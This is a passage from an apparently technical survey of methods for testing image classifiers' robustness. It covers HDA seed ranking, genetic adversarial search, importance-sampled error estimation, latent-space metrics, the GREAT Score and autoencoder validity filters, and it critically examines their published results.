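The FID scores must be on a different scale from those of Ghosh and colleagues, whose VAE scored over 100 on CIFAR-10, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two columns. Uniform codes are also an easy baseline to beat, because many of them fall where there are no images. The result shows that the density is concentrated roughly where the images are, but not that it ranks real images correctly, which choosing seeds requires.

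The last column is more worrying, because the clusters for SVHN are almost unrelated to which digit a picture shows. A dense region there probably reflects common colours and lighting more than common digits. The VAE still did better than principal component analysis, a standard linear way to compress data, on all five datasets.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the training data follow the operational profile, even though Zhao and colleagues warned in their earlier outline that the two may differ.

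### Ranking the seeds

Measuring the failure probability around every image would use up the testing budget, so HDA predicts it from one of two cheap signs of weakness:

$$S_{\text{grad}} = \lVert\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\rVert_\infty, \qquad S_{\text{sep}} = \min_{\hat x:\,\hat y\neq y}\lVert f(x)-f(\hat x)\rVert_\infty$$

J, the prediction loss, is the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the true label. A large gradient means small changes to the image have a large effect on the loss. The second sign, the separation distance, compares the classifier's outputs for the seed with its outputs for images of other classes. A small distance means the classifier hardly distinguishes the seed from some image of another class. A tester can compute this distance from the outputs alone, without access to the network's internals.

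Huang and colleagues compared the gradient and the separation distance with failure probabilities from Webb and colleagues' estimator on 1,000 random test images per dataset. On logarithmic scales, the absolute correlations were 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient and 0.56 to 0.79 for the separation distance. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation, which is enough for a rough ranking.

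The tester puts density and weakness on the same scale, multiplies them and keeps the k images with the highest products. This follows the reliability model of Zhao and colleagues, in which each region contributes its probability times its failure probability. A small separation distance marks a weak seed, so the tester has to invert the distance before multiplying. Huang and colleagues' list of instructions omits this step.

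Here is the ranking for three invented images, with every quantity already between 0 and 1:

| Image | Density | Separation distance | Weakness (1 − distance) | Density × weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Slightly curled 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Odd 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With k = 1, the tester picks the curled 7. Without the inversion, the plain 7 would rank first at 0.72, and the tester would use the whole budget on the most robust of the three images. The odd 4 ranks last, even though the classifier is weakest on it.

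Ranking images by density is easier to defend than using density to weight an average. The tester is deciding which faults to fix first, and fixing one in a dense region should help with more future images. But the density still depends on the encoder's coordinates, and the top k images can be near-copies of each other.

### A genetic search inside the ball

The search around each seed has two aims that conflict, because larger changes fool the classifier more easily but are also easier to see. HDA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate images and lets the better ones produce the next generation:

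1. Add uniform noise to the seed to make 1,000 candidates, all inside the ball.
2. Compute the prediction loss J for each candidate. A positive value means that it fools the classifier.
3. If most candidates don't fool the classifier yet, choose parents by J alone. Otherwise choose them by J + αL, where L measures image quality, for example by the mean squared difference from the seed with its sign reversed.
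4. Pair the parents and swap a random half of their pixels.
5. Alter some pixels at random without leaving the ball.
6. Return to step 2 with the parents and children. Stop after 500 rounds, or earlier if the scores settle, and keep the candidates with the best combined scores.

The search reverses the switch in step 3 and goes back to J if cleaning up the images makes most of them harmless again. When Huang and colleagues used the combined score throughout, the share of adversarial candidates fell to zero as α grew, but with the switch it stayed at about 60%.

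The ball has a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Both radii are well inside the limits set by r-separation, and the ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are about a third of those Dong and colleagues used, so the seed's label is more likely to hold throughout the ball.

HDA makes every candidate test image by slightly changing the pixels of a real image, not by decoding a latent code, so a blurry decoder can't spoil the tests as it can in other methods. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, search the latent space and decode what they find. For one traffic-sign classifier, this raised the share of failing tests from 8% with random codes to 76%. But their autoencoder produced only blurred images for CIFAR-100, so they could not test a classifier on that dataset.

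Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, move a seed image's latent code a short way towards the code of an image from another class, then decode the result. When they test a single classifier, they count a failure whenever its answer for the decoded image differs from its answer for the original, so a change caused by reconstruction alone would also count.

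### Which part of the method does the work

Huang and colleagues trained ten classifiers on each of five datasets, with average test accuracies from 88.3% on CIFAR-10 to 98.7% on MNIST. The seeds that HDA selected had 3.5 to 12 times the density of random seeds. They also had much higher failure probabilities, with a geometric average of about 29% on FashionMNIST, compared with 3 in ten million for random seeds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since they selected the seeds for these two properties.

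A more informative experiment combined each of the two ways of choosing seeds with each of three ways of searching around them. The searches included a PGD attack and coverage-guided testing, which alters images to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. The table shows the percentage of seeds around which each search found an adversarial example, first for random seeds and then for selected ones.

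| Dataset | PGD | Coverage-guided | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42.2 → 78.5 | 0.02 → 3.0 | 20.8 → 67.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 → 100 | 15.3 → 48.5 | 99.9 → 100 |
| SVHN | 95.1 → 98.9 | 1.4 → 13.8 | 84.3 → 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 → 100 | 15.0 → 44.9 | 100 → 100 |
| CelebA | 98.9 → 100 | 8.0 → 28.6 | 100 → 100 |

Selecting seeds helped every search that had room to improve. The genetic search was no better than PGD at finding failures, and it was much slower, taking 204 seconds on MNIST against 0.03 for PGD, and 709 seconds on CIFAR-10 against 10. This is partly because PGD uses the network's gradients and the genetic search doesn't. But the genetic search produced cleaner images. With selected seeds, its FID was 0.04 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.70 and 99 for PGD.

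HDA also did far better than AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks, but probably because of the seeds it started from. On CIFAR-10, it found adversarial examples for 87% of its seeds, against 42% for AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training affects HDA less. However, HDA's seeds were chosen for their weakness, while AutoAttack's were random. When both methods used random seeds on normally trained MNIST networks, AutoAttack succeeded on 79% of seeds and the genetic search on 21%. Running AutoAttack on the selected seeds would show whether the seeds explain HDA's advantage.

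The last comparison was with a method that samples tests directly from the latent space. The average pixel distance between its adversarial examples and their seeds was 0.56 on MNIST and 0.25 on SVHN, compared with 0.08 and 0.03 for HDA. A large pixel distance doesn't prove that the label has changed, but in one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a seed showing a 7 turned into something that looks like a 1, so a classifier that answers "1" would be right.

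### Retraining on the failures

The purpose of finding these failures is to fix them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their MNIST and SVHN networks on adversarial examples from each method, then tested the networks on 10,000 new examples. The original networks had misclassified all of the new examples, so their accuracy started at zero. The column headings give the number of examples used for fine-tuning, and "Autoencoder filter" is a method that uses an autoencoder to reject invalid tests.

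| Source of examples | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 5,000 | SVHN, 500 | SVHN, 5,000 | SVHN, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 84.1% | 46.4% | 72.9% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 48.9% | 16.2% | 38.6% | 56.6% |
| Autoencoder filter | 40.2% | 45.7% | 11.2% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Latent sampling | 37.7% | 47.3% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| HDA | 89.7% | 96.7% | 51.2% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

HDA has the best result in every column, but the test favours it. Huang and colleagues searched for the new examples "according to local distribution", that is, for the same kind of barely visible change that HDA produces. A network fine-tuned on such changes should do well on more of them.

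The new examples also surround the same 10,000 images that supplied the seeds for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples used all of those images. This overlap matters less with 5,000 examples, which came from only 1,000 seeds, and HDA still led PGD by 14 points on SVHN in that setting. Testing with AutoAttack around images that no method had used would be more convincing.

The definition of the score is also flawed. It calls for validation images drawn according to latent density and then weights them by that density, so it counts frequency at least twice.

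Fine-tuning also made the SVHN networks less accurate on ordinary images. With 50,000 HDA examples, test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, so the error rate nearly quadrupled. With PGD examples, it fell to 63.8%. Either kind of fine-tuning would do more harm than good for a camera that adds little noise. With 500 HDA examples, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but the network still misclassified about half of the new adversarial examples.

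### Finding failures and estimating their rate

HDA found an adversarial example around every seed it selected on CIFAR-10. Such a high rate is expected, because HDA looks for failures where they are most likely. The rate measures how well the search works, not how often the classifiers fail in general.

The tester also cannot correct the figure afterwards, because images outside the top k had no chance of selection. A correction requires every image that might fail to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

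Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, use this idea in a method called DeepEST. It samples images that seem likely to fail more often, then gives each failure less weight the more likely its image was to be chosen. The simplest version of the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

N is the number of images collected from operation, n is the number of draws, z_i is 1 if the classifier misclassifies the drawn image and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance of picking that image on each draw.

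For example, suppose that a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, and that 80 of those errors are among the 1,000 images it classifies with low confidence. The tester makes each low-confidence image nine times as likely to be picked as any other, so about half the draws come from each group. In 200 draws, the tester can expect about eight errors among the low-confidence images and 0.2 among the rest, compared with two in total under random sampling. To correct for the uneven sampling, each error on a low-confidence image adds 0.001 to the estimated error rate and each error on another image adds 0.009. The estimate therefore averages 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01, which is the true error rate. Its standard error is 0.005, compared with 0.007 for random sampling.

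The tester therefore finds four times as many failures and gets a slightly better estimate from the same number of labels. The weakness is that a single failure on an image that looked safe raises the estimate by an amount almost equal to the true failure rate.

In Guerriero and colleagues' tests with 200 labels, DeepEST found 65 of the 132 errors of one MNIST network, while random sampling found about three. They report that DeepEST generally finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as random sampling, but on CIFAR-100, where errors are common, it found only 2.3 times as many (131 against 57). *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight sampling techniques. DeepEST found the most failures in most settings but was one of the two techniques with the least accurate estimates. The simple formula above was a good compromise on MNIST, where it found 70 failures against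 15 for random sampling and gave similarly accurate estimates.

An HDA tester could borrow this approach by drawing seeds at random with known, unequal chances instead of taking the top k. Those chances should not depend on density. If the images already come from operation and each test either passes or fails, the ideal chance of picking an image is proportional to the square root of its failure probability, however common that kind of image is. Multiplying by density would make unusual images very unlikely to be picked, and the estimate would jump sharply whenever one was picked and failed.

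DeepEST's results suggest favouring low density in some cases. One version gives priority to images whose neuron activations are rare, as measured by a kernel density estimate. On the same MNIST network, it found 24 errors where random sampling found three. On a CIFAR-10 network, both methods found 38. This evidence is indirect, because the densities describe the classifier's activations rather than a VAE's codes. Still, it suggests that on MNIST, HDA ranks many of the misclassified images low.

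### Rare inputs that matter

The tests avoid rare inputs intentionally, because some bugs appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. That reasoning is sound for a single machine, but 100,000 vehicles running the same classifier accumulate 5,000 years of use in about 18 days.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose one scene makes up a tenth of all inputs and causes an error once in every 1,000 appearances, and each error does one unit of harm. Another scene occurs once in 100,000 inputs and causes an error half the time, and each error does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm per input is 0.0001 units for the common scene and 0.005 units for the rare one. HDA would probably test the common scene first, because it ranks by density and weakness, and neither reflects harm.

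Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, take the opposite approach and generate tests from thinly populated parts of a VAE's latent space. They cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. In one MNIST example, they draw codes from a shell that holds only about one in 10,000 codes under the VAE's prior. When generating rare inputs, their method found 111 times as many faults as SINVAD, an earlier latent-space search.

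Neither kind of search can show that the remaining failures are rare or harmless. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), three of whom also worked on HDA, acknowledge that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but can't give a deterministic guarantee of safety. They propose running the classifier alongside a monitor that warns when an input resembles past mistakes.

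## Sampling from a generative model instead of weighting data

Density weighting and seed selection both start from existing images. A tester can instead draw new images from a generative model trained to imitate the data. Common kinds of image then appear more often in the sample, so a plain average already accounts for their frequency, and weighting by density would count it twice. However, every result depends on how well the model imitates the data.

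Igor Buzhinsky and colleagues proposed "latent space performance metrics" in 2020 and published the journal version in 2023. To compute these metrics, they test a classifier on images decoded from random codes and look for the smallest change to a code that alters the classifier's prediction. A later method, the GREAT Score, uses generated images to estimate how far a typical image is from its nearest adversarial example.

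### Accuracy and robustness measured on codes

Buzhinsky and colleagues use a separate generative model for each class, or one model that takes the class as an input. A model for 7s turns a code of standard normal random numbers into a picture of a 7, so the tester knows the label in advance. Some of the models can also turn a real image into such a code.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Latent generation accuracy | Share of images decoded from random codes that the classifier labels correctly |
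| Latent reconstruction accuracy | The same share for real images after encoding and decoding |
| Latent noise accuracy | Share of correct answers after adding random noise to the code of one real image |
| Latent adversarial severity | Average size of the smallest code change that alters the classifier's answer |
| Latent adversarial accuracy | Share of images for which a search finds no such change within a fixed radius |

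The tester picks each class as often as it occurs in the data. One minus the latent generation accuracy is therefore the pmi for images drawn from the generator. This matches the real pmi if the generator reproduces the operational profile.

The noise needs some care, because simply adding random numbers to a code would make it longer than the codes the generator saw in training. Buzhinsky and colleagues shrink the result to compensate. For a code z, a noise strength a and a vector u of standard normal numbers, the noisy code is

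$$z' = \frac{z + a\,u}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

If z has variance 1 in every coordinate, so does z′, and noisy codes follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. With a = 1, the formula shrinks the original code by 29% before adding the noise. Shrinking usually makes the decoded image look more like an average member of its class.

### Searching for the nearest failure

The search for a failure starts from the shrunken code. It looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the decoded image change label:

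$$\rho(z) = \min_{\Delta} \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}} \quad \text{such that} \quad f\!\left(D_y\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+a^2}} + \Delta\right)\right) \neq y$$

D_y is the generator for class y, and d is the number of latent dimensions. Dividing by √d gives a typical code a length of about 1, so a distance of 0.1 is a tenth of that length. The search is a version of PGD that works on codes:

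1. Decode the current code and compute the classifier's margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score.
2. Calculate how the margin changes with each coordinate of the code. This means following the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator.
3. Take a step that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the allowed ball around the starting code, move back to the ball.
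4. Repeat until the margin is negative or the steps run out.

To estimate the smallest change, Buzhinsky and colleagues started with a large ball and small steps. Whenever they found a solution, they used its length as the radius for the next attempt. They also tried DeepFool, but it often diverged. Any such search can miss the nearest failure, so the resulting robustness figures are probably too high.

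### How a latent ball differs from a pixel ball

A pixel ball of radius 0.1 around a photograph of a face contains the same face with varying amounts of grain. A latent ball around the photograph's code contains other faces, perhaps with the head turned or with different hair. Two images in the latent ball can therefore be far apart in pixel space. A grainy copy of the original may be outside the latent ball, because the generator never produces that kind of grain.

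Members of the ball can also differ in their true class. r-separation doesn't prevent this because it concerns pixel distances. Using one generator per class is meant to solve the problem, but an unusual code could still make the generator for 4s produce an image that looks more like a 9, and a changed prediction would then be correct. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that in one of their tasks, recognizing gender from faces, a nonexistent person may have no correct label. They measure only changes in the classifier's prediction and did not ask people to check the images.

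Random noise and attacks differ as much in latent space as they do in pixel space. With a = 0.5, random latent noise has a typical length of 0.45, at least four times the average length of the smallest harmful change on faces and indoor or outdoor scenes. Yet for one image that was difficult for an ordinary classifier, 82.5% of the noisy versions still got the right label.

Latent distance also depends on the generator's coordinates, even when the codes are required to follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating each code by an angle that depends on its length preserves this distribution but changes the distances between codes. Latent generation accuracy doesn't have this problem because it uses no distances.

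### Results on digits, faces, scenes and ImageNet

For MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They used generative autoencoders for faces from CelebA and for photographs of bedrooms and churches from LSUN. They trained 15 small classifiers on each of these tasks, three for each type of training.

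The table shows the averages for faces and scenes. Pixel distance is the size of the smallest harmful change to the pixels, and latent distance is the size of the smallest harmful change to the code of a reconstructed image, with a = 1. "Augmentation" means training on altered copies of images, such as slightly rotated or recoloured ones.

| Training | Faces: accuracy | Faces: pixel distance | Faces: latent distance | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: pixel distance | Scenes: latent distance |
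|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.065 | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.056 |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.088 | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.086 |
| Augmentation | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.084 | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.088 |
| Noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.079 | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.087 |
| Augmentation and noise | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.074 | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.082 |

Compared with ordinary training, training with noise increased the pixel distance about fourfold for faces and sixfold for scenes, but hardly changed the latent distance. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that latent robustness is instead associated with accuracy on clean images. They suggest this may be because both measure errors on natural images, which are random for accuracy and chosen by an adversary for latent robustness.

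The evidence for this link is mixed. Across the five rows of the table, the correlation between accuracy and latent distance is 0.95 for faces but 0.36 for scenes. Accuracy correlates more consistently with the share of reconstructed images that withstood changes of up to 0.1, at about 0.9 for both tasks. Buzhinsky and colleagues call their results on latent versus conventional robustness inconclusive, since the correlation was slightly positive for distances and negative for shares.

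The MNIST results are harder to use because some of the "failures" may be malformed digits. The smallest harmful changes were about 0.3 to 0.37 long, and they moved codes into regions where the generators had not been trained.

For ImageNet, Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five existing classifiers on images from BigGAN, a large GAN that takes the class as an input.

| Classifier | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
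|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 50.2% | 68.3% | 0.0004 | 0.062 |
| AlexNet | 49.5% | 72.1% | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| ResNet | 64.2% | 77.9% | 0.0006 | 0.094 |
| ResNeXt | 72.2% | 76.1% | 0.0008 | 0.091 |
| Trained for robustness | 52.2% | 72.9% | 0.0110 | 0.098 |

Clean accuracy again correlated with latent robustness, with coefficients of 0.47 to 0.68 depending on the metric. The robust classifier's pixel distance was about 14 times that of its nearest competitor, but its latent distance was only slightly larger. Its latent distance was still a third larger than that of AlexNet, which has similar accuracy. Robust training may therefore have helped somewhat, but five classifiers with different designs are not enough to establish this.

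A tester should therefore not use latent robustness as a substitute for pixel robustness. A classifier can handle natural variation in its subjects well and still be easy to attack.

### The GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use generated images without searching for failures at all. For each one, they compute a score from the classifier's confidence:

1. Pick a class y at random and a standard normal code z.
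2. Generate an image G(z) of that class.
3. Run the classifier once and read its outputs, each between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract the highest output for a wrong class from the output for y, and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Multiply by the square root of π/2, which is about 1.253.

In symbols, the score of one image is

$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{f_y(G(z)) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(G(z)),\; 0\Big\}$$

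The GREAT Score is the unweighted average of the per-image scores. If the classifier gives 0.7 to the true class and 0.2 to the next most likely class, the image scores 1.253 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero.

Li and colleagues interpret this score as a certified lower bound on the average Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example. The classifier in the example would then withstand any change to the image shorter than 0.63, where the length is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

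### The smoothing argument

The factor 1.253 comes from a result about smoothing. Adding standard normal noise to the input of any function h with values between 0 and 1, then averaging the outputs, gives a function that can't change faster than √(2/π), or about 0.8, per unit of distance. If this averaged function has the value m at some point, it can't fall to zero within a distance of m/√(2/π) ≈ 1.253m.

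Li and colleagues' proof wrongly applies this result to a shift in the pixels. Their average runs over random codes, so the limit applies to a shift in the code. The generator, which maps codes to images, may turn a small step in the code into a large change in the image, or a large step into a small change. The argument also concerns a margin averaged over all generated images, so even when the average is positive, a tiny change can still fool the classifier on some of them.

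An image's score need not be a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gives 1 to its chosen class and 0 to the others, right up to the boundary between classes. An image very close to the boundary then gets the maximum score, 1.253, although an almost invisible change would fool the classifier.

Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 generated CIFAR-10 images with the distances that an attack found, and each score was smaller than the corresponding distance. This agrees with the claimed bound but doesn't prove it, since the scores may just have been low for that network. The GREAT Score is therefore best treated as a measure of average confidence that may correlate with robustness.

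A valid version of the argument needs noise in the same space as the attack. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) follows this approach for the features that a network extracts. It averages a score S between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise added to the input itself, and proves that

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\ge\; \sigma\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(S(x'))\big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25, an attacker would have to move the input by at least 0.32 to lower S from 0.9 to 0.5. The guarantee covers the averaged score rather than a single run of the network. Estimating that average takes many runs, and using a thousand noisy copies per image would remove most of the GREAT Score's speed advantage.

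### How many images the average needs

Li and colleagues also give a guarantee about sampling error. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the average over n images is within t of the generator's true average if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{32\,e\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{t^2}$$

where e is about 2.718. For 500 images and 95% confidence, t is about 0.8, or 1.0 after restoring the factor of 1.253, which the proof leaves out. The score itself can only range from 0 to 1.253, so this guarantee is nearly useless at the sample size they used.

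The formula is far more conservative than necessary. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average of bounded numbers. For a single average over 500 images, it gives a margin of about 0.076. This fits the experiments of Li and colleagues, in which the score was quite stable from about 500 images upwards. But 0.076 is larger than the gap between many neighbouring networks in their ranking. Using the same images for every network should make comparisons more precise. None of these margins includes errors in the generator.

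### Agreement with attack-based rankings

Li and colleagues tested whether the score reflects robustness by ranking 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using 500 images from StyleGAN2, a GAN. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The calibrated version of the score adjusts a "temperature", a number that makes the classifier's outputs more or less extreme, to bring the scores closer to the results of an attack.

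| GREAT Score compared with | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, using real test images | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The score agreed better with attacks on different images than with attacks on the same images, the opposite of what one would expect. The uncalibrated 0.66 also seems to come from real images, because the published scores give 0.66 for 500 real test images and 0.62 for generated images.

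The calibrated correlation of 0.90 is probably too optimistic. Li and colleagues tried four ways of converting the networks' raw scores into outputs, found the best temperature for each, and kept the conversion that worked best on these same networks. The four correlations with RobustBench were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90. Softmax, the usual conversion, gave −0.50, which means the networks that scored higher tended to be less robust. A fair test would choose the conversion and temperature on some networks and then rank others.

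On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the GREAT Score and RobustBench was 0.8 without calibration. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five networks, and a random ranking would do at least as well about one time in 15. The two rankings also use different measures of distance, since RobustBench limits the largest pixel change on ImageNet.

The score's clearest advantage is speed. Computing it took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while AutoAttack took 3.6 to 61 seconds. For 500 images, the score takes less than 20 seconds and AutoAttack takes from half an hour to eight and a half hours.

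It also needs only the classifier's outputs, so Li and colleagues could test six online services that guess gender from a photograph. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and took the labels from another classifier. All six services scored lower on faces with eyeglasses than on faces without, from Baidu (0.931 against 1.134) to BetaFace (0.547 against 0.973). Under an attack that used only its outputs, DeepFace still correctly classified 66% of the faces with eyeglasses and 89% of those without, which supports this pattern.

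Comparisons within one service are more reliable than comparisons between services, because each company may scale its confidence values differently, which would change the GREAT Score without changing any predicted label. The eyeglasses result also depends on the classifier that labelled the images. If eyeglasses confused that classifier too, its wrong labels would lower the GREAT Scores.

### Scores for each class

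A classifier can score well on average but badly on one class. Shah and colleagues calculated the GREAT Score for each class, using the same 17 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. Cats had the lowest score on 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs on the other four. One network scored 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats. Two ImageNet networks had at least one class with a score of 0.000.

They also tried to calibrate the scores without attacks, by choosing the temperature at which the scores' ranking of networks best matches the ranking by clean accuracy. They report a correlation with RobustBench of 0.871 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on ImageNet. But the calibrated CIFAR-10 scores in their appendix give only about 0.52, lower than the 0.66 without calibration. The 0.871 may be the correlation with clean accuracy, which the procedure maximizes.

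The idea is also risky in principle, because Shah and colleagues assume that more robust networks are more accurate, which they acknowledge may hold only among networks with similar defences. In PRBench, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was less accurate than the ordinary one but much harder to attack, so calibrating on these two would favour the wrong network.

The scores by class probably describe real images rather than generated ones. Shah and colleagues mention generated samples, but their averages nearly match those Li and colleagues published for real test images. For one network, Shah and colleagues report 0.465, and Li and colleagues report 0.465 for real images and 0.507 for generated ones. A tester with enough labelled images from operation can calculate the score on those without a generator.

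### When the generator misses part of the data

Both methods assume that the generator produces each kind of image about as often as it occurs in operation, and that each image belongs to the intended class. Li and colleagues cite proofs that some GANs approach the true distribution under certain conditions, but these proofs don't show how close a particular trained generator is to it. In their experiments with six generators, those with better image quality gave rankings closer to RobustBench's.

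In the delivery-van example, the true pmi is 1.9%. Sampling from a generator that never learned to produce night scenes would give an estimate of 1%, the daytime error rate. Drawing more images would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

The tester can also overestimate the classifier's error rate. If 5% of the generated images show the wrong class and the classifier labels them correctly, the tester will count those correct answers as failures. A true error rate of 1% would then look like about 6%.

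In the published experiments, classifiers usually appeared more robust on generated images than on real ones. For all 17 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 5 to 14 percentage points higher on generated images than on the real test set. The GREAT Score was 9% to 40% higher on generated images for 15 of the networks and the same for the other two. One likely reason is that the generator and the classifiers learned from the same or similar training images.

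The ImageNet results of Buzhinsky and colleagues show the same problem. AlexNet misclassified 50.5% of real images but only 27.9% of generated ones, so using generated images would have nearly halved its estimated pmi. The classifiers' ranking also changed, with ResNet ahead of ResNeXt on generated images but behind it on real ones. Part of the difference arose because Buzhinsky and colleagues shrank the codes by a quarter to improve image quality, which also makes unusual images rarer.

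A tester can correct the mix of classes, because the generator takes the class as an input. The network that scored 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats averages 0.488 when all ten classes are equally common. If 55% of the images in operation were cats and each of the other classes made up 5%, the average would be 0.353. But if the generator draws only well-lit cats, changing the share of cats won't show how the classifier handles cats at night.

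## Using an autoencoder to decide which test images are valid

Each image in a robustness test has to look like something the classifier should recognize, and its intended label has to be correct. If a generated image is a smudge, it hardly matters which label the classifier gives it.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) uses a VAE to reject images that look unlike the training data. The filter ignores labels, so it would accept a 7 that has turned into a clean 1.

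### Scoring an image by how well a VAE redraws it

Dola and colleagues train the VAE on the same dataset as the classifier. Its decoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel instead of a finished image. To score an image x, the program encodes it, decodes a random code z from the encoder's distribution, and calculates how probable the original pixels are under the resulting means and spreads. The result is the reconstruction probability. If the pixels are independent and Gaussian, its logarithm is

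$$\log p(x|z) = -\sum_j \left(\frac{(x_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \ln\sigma_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi\right)$$

The reconstruction probability is high when the VAE can redraw the image closely, whereas the latent density in the main papers measures how common the image's code is. A speckled 7 can have nearly the same code as a clean 7, and so a high latent density, but a very low reconstruction probability. Suppose that the decoder's standard deviation for a background pixel is 0.05 and noise brightens that pixel by 0.2. The logarithm of the reconstruction probability then falls by 0.2²/(2 × 0.05²) = 8, and by 4,000 if 500 pixels change this much. This kind of filter would therefore probably reject many of the noisy images that Dong and colleagues test in their MNIST balls.

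The tester also needs a threshold, and choosing one requires examples of invalid images. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as invalid digits, and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as invalid house numbers. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected images that are invalid) and recall (the share of invalid images that the filter rejects).

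| Valid images | Invalid images | F-measure | Valid images rejected | Invalid images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.99 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 2.4% | 6.2% |

They avoided training the filter on CIFAR-10, because such a model can rate house numbers above its own kind of image.

Rejecting 0.3% of real digits could matter because the MNIST classifiers in the study misclassify only about 1% of test digits. Unusual digits are probably hard for both the autoencoder and the classifier, so the filter could remove up to a third of the classifier's errors on real images. For SVHN, the same calculation gives roughly half.

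The threshold separates digits from clothes, but the tester needs to separate distorted digits that people can still read from ones they can't.

### Invalid tests from three generators

Dola and colleagues applied the filter to three existing test generators, using four MNIST and four SVHN networks. DeepXplore follows gradients towards images on which several networks disagree, either by changing the lighting or by covering parts of the image (occlusion and blackout). DLFuzz does something similar with a single network. DeepConcolic combines symbolic analysis of the network with running it on actual inputs. Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN.

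| Tests | Invalid according to the VAE | Invalid according to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore on MNIST, occlusion | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore on MNIST, lighting | 94% and 63% on two networks, under 1% on the others | a high share |
| DeepXplore on MNIST, blackout | under 1% | 0% |
| DLFuzz on MNIST | 36–46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth | 100% |
| DLFuzz on SVHN | 9–20% | over 60% |
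| DeepConcolic on both | 100% | 100% |

On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the tests. That figure deserves little weight because the VAE and the other filter, PixelCNN++, disagree so much. Both had an F-measure of 0.99 at telling digits from clothes, yet for one MNIST network, the VAE accepted more than 99% of DLFuzz's tests while PixelCNN++ accepted none. The study had no human labels, which could have shown which filter was right.

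The results are still a good reason to distrust neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates strongly. Testers often treat higher coverage as a sign of more thorough testing. In 72% of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones, so maximizing coverage gives testers no reason to avoid invalid images.

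### Adding the score to the search

A generator can also use the score while it searches. Dola and colleagues added the reconstruction probability R(x) to DeepXplore's objective:

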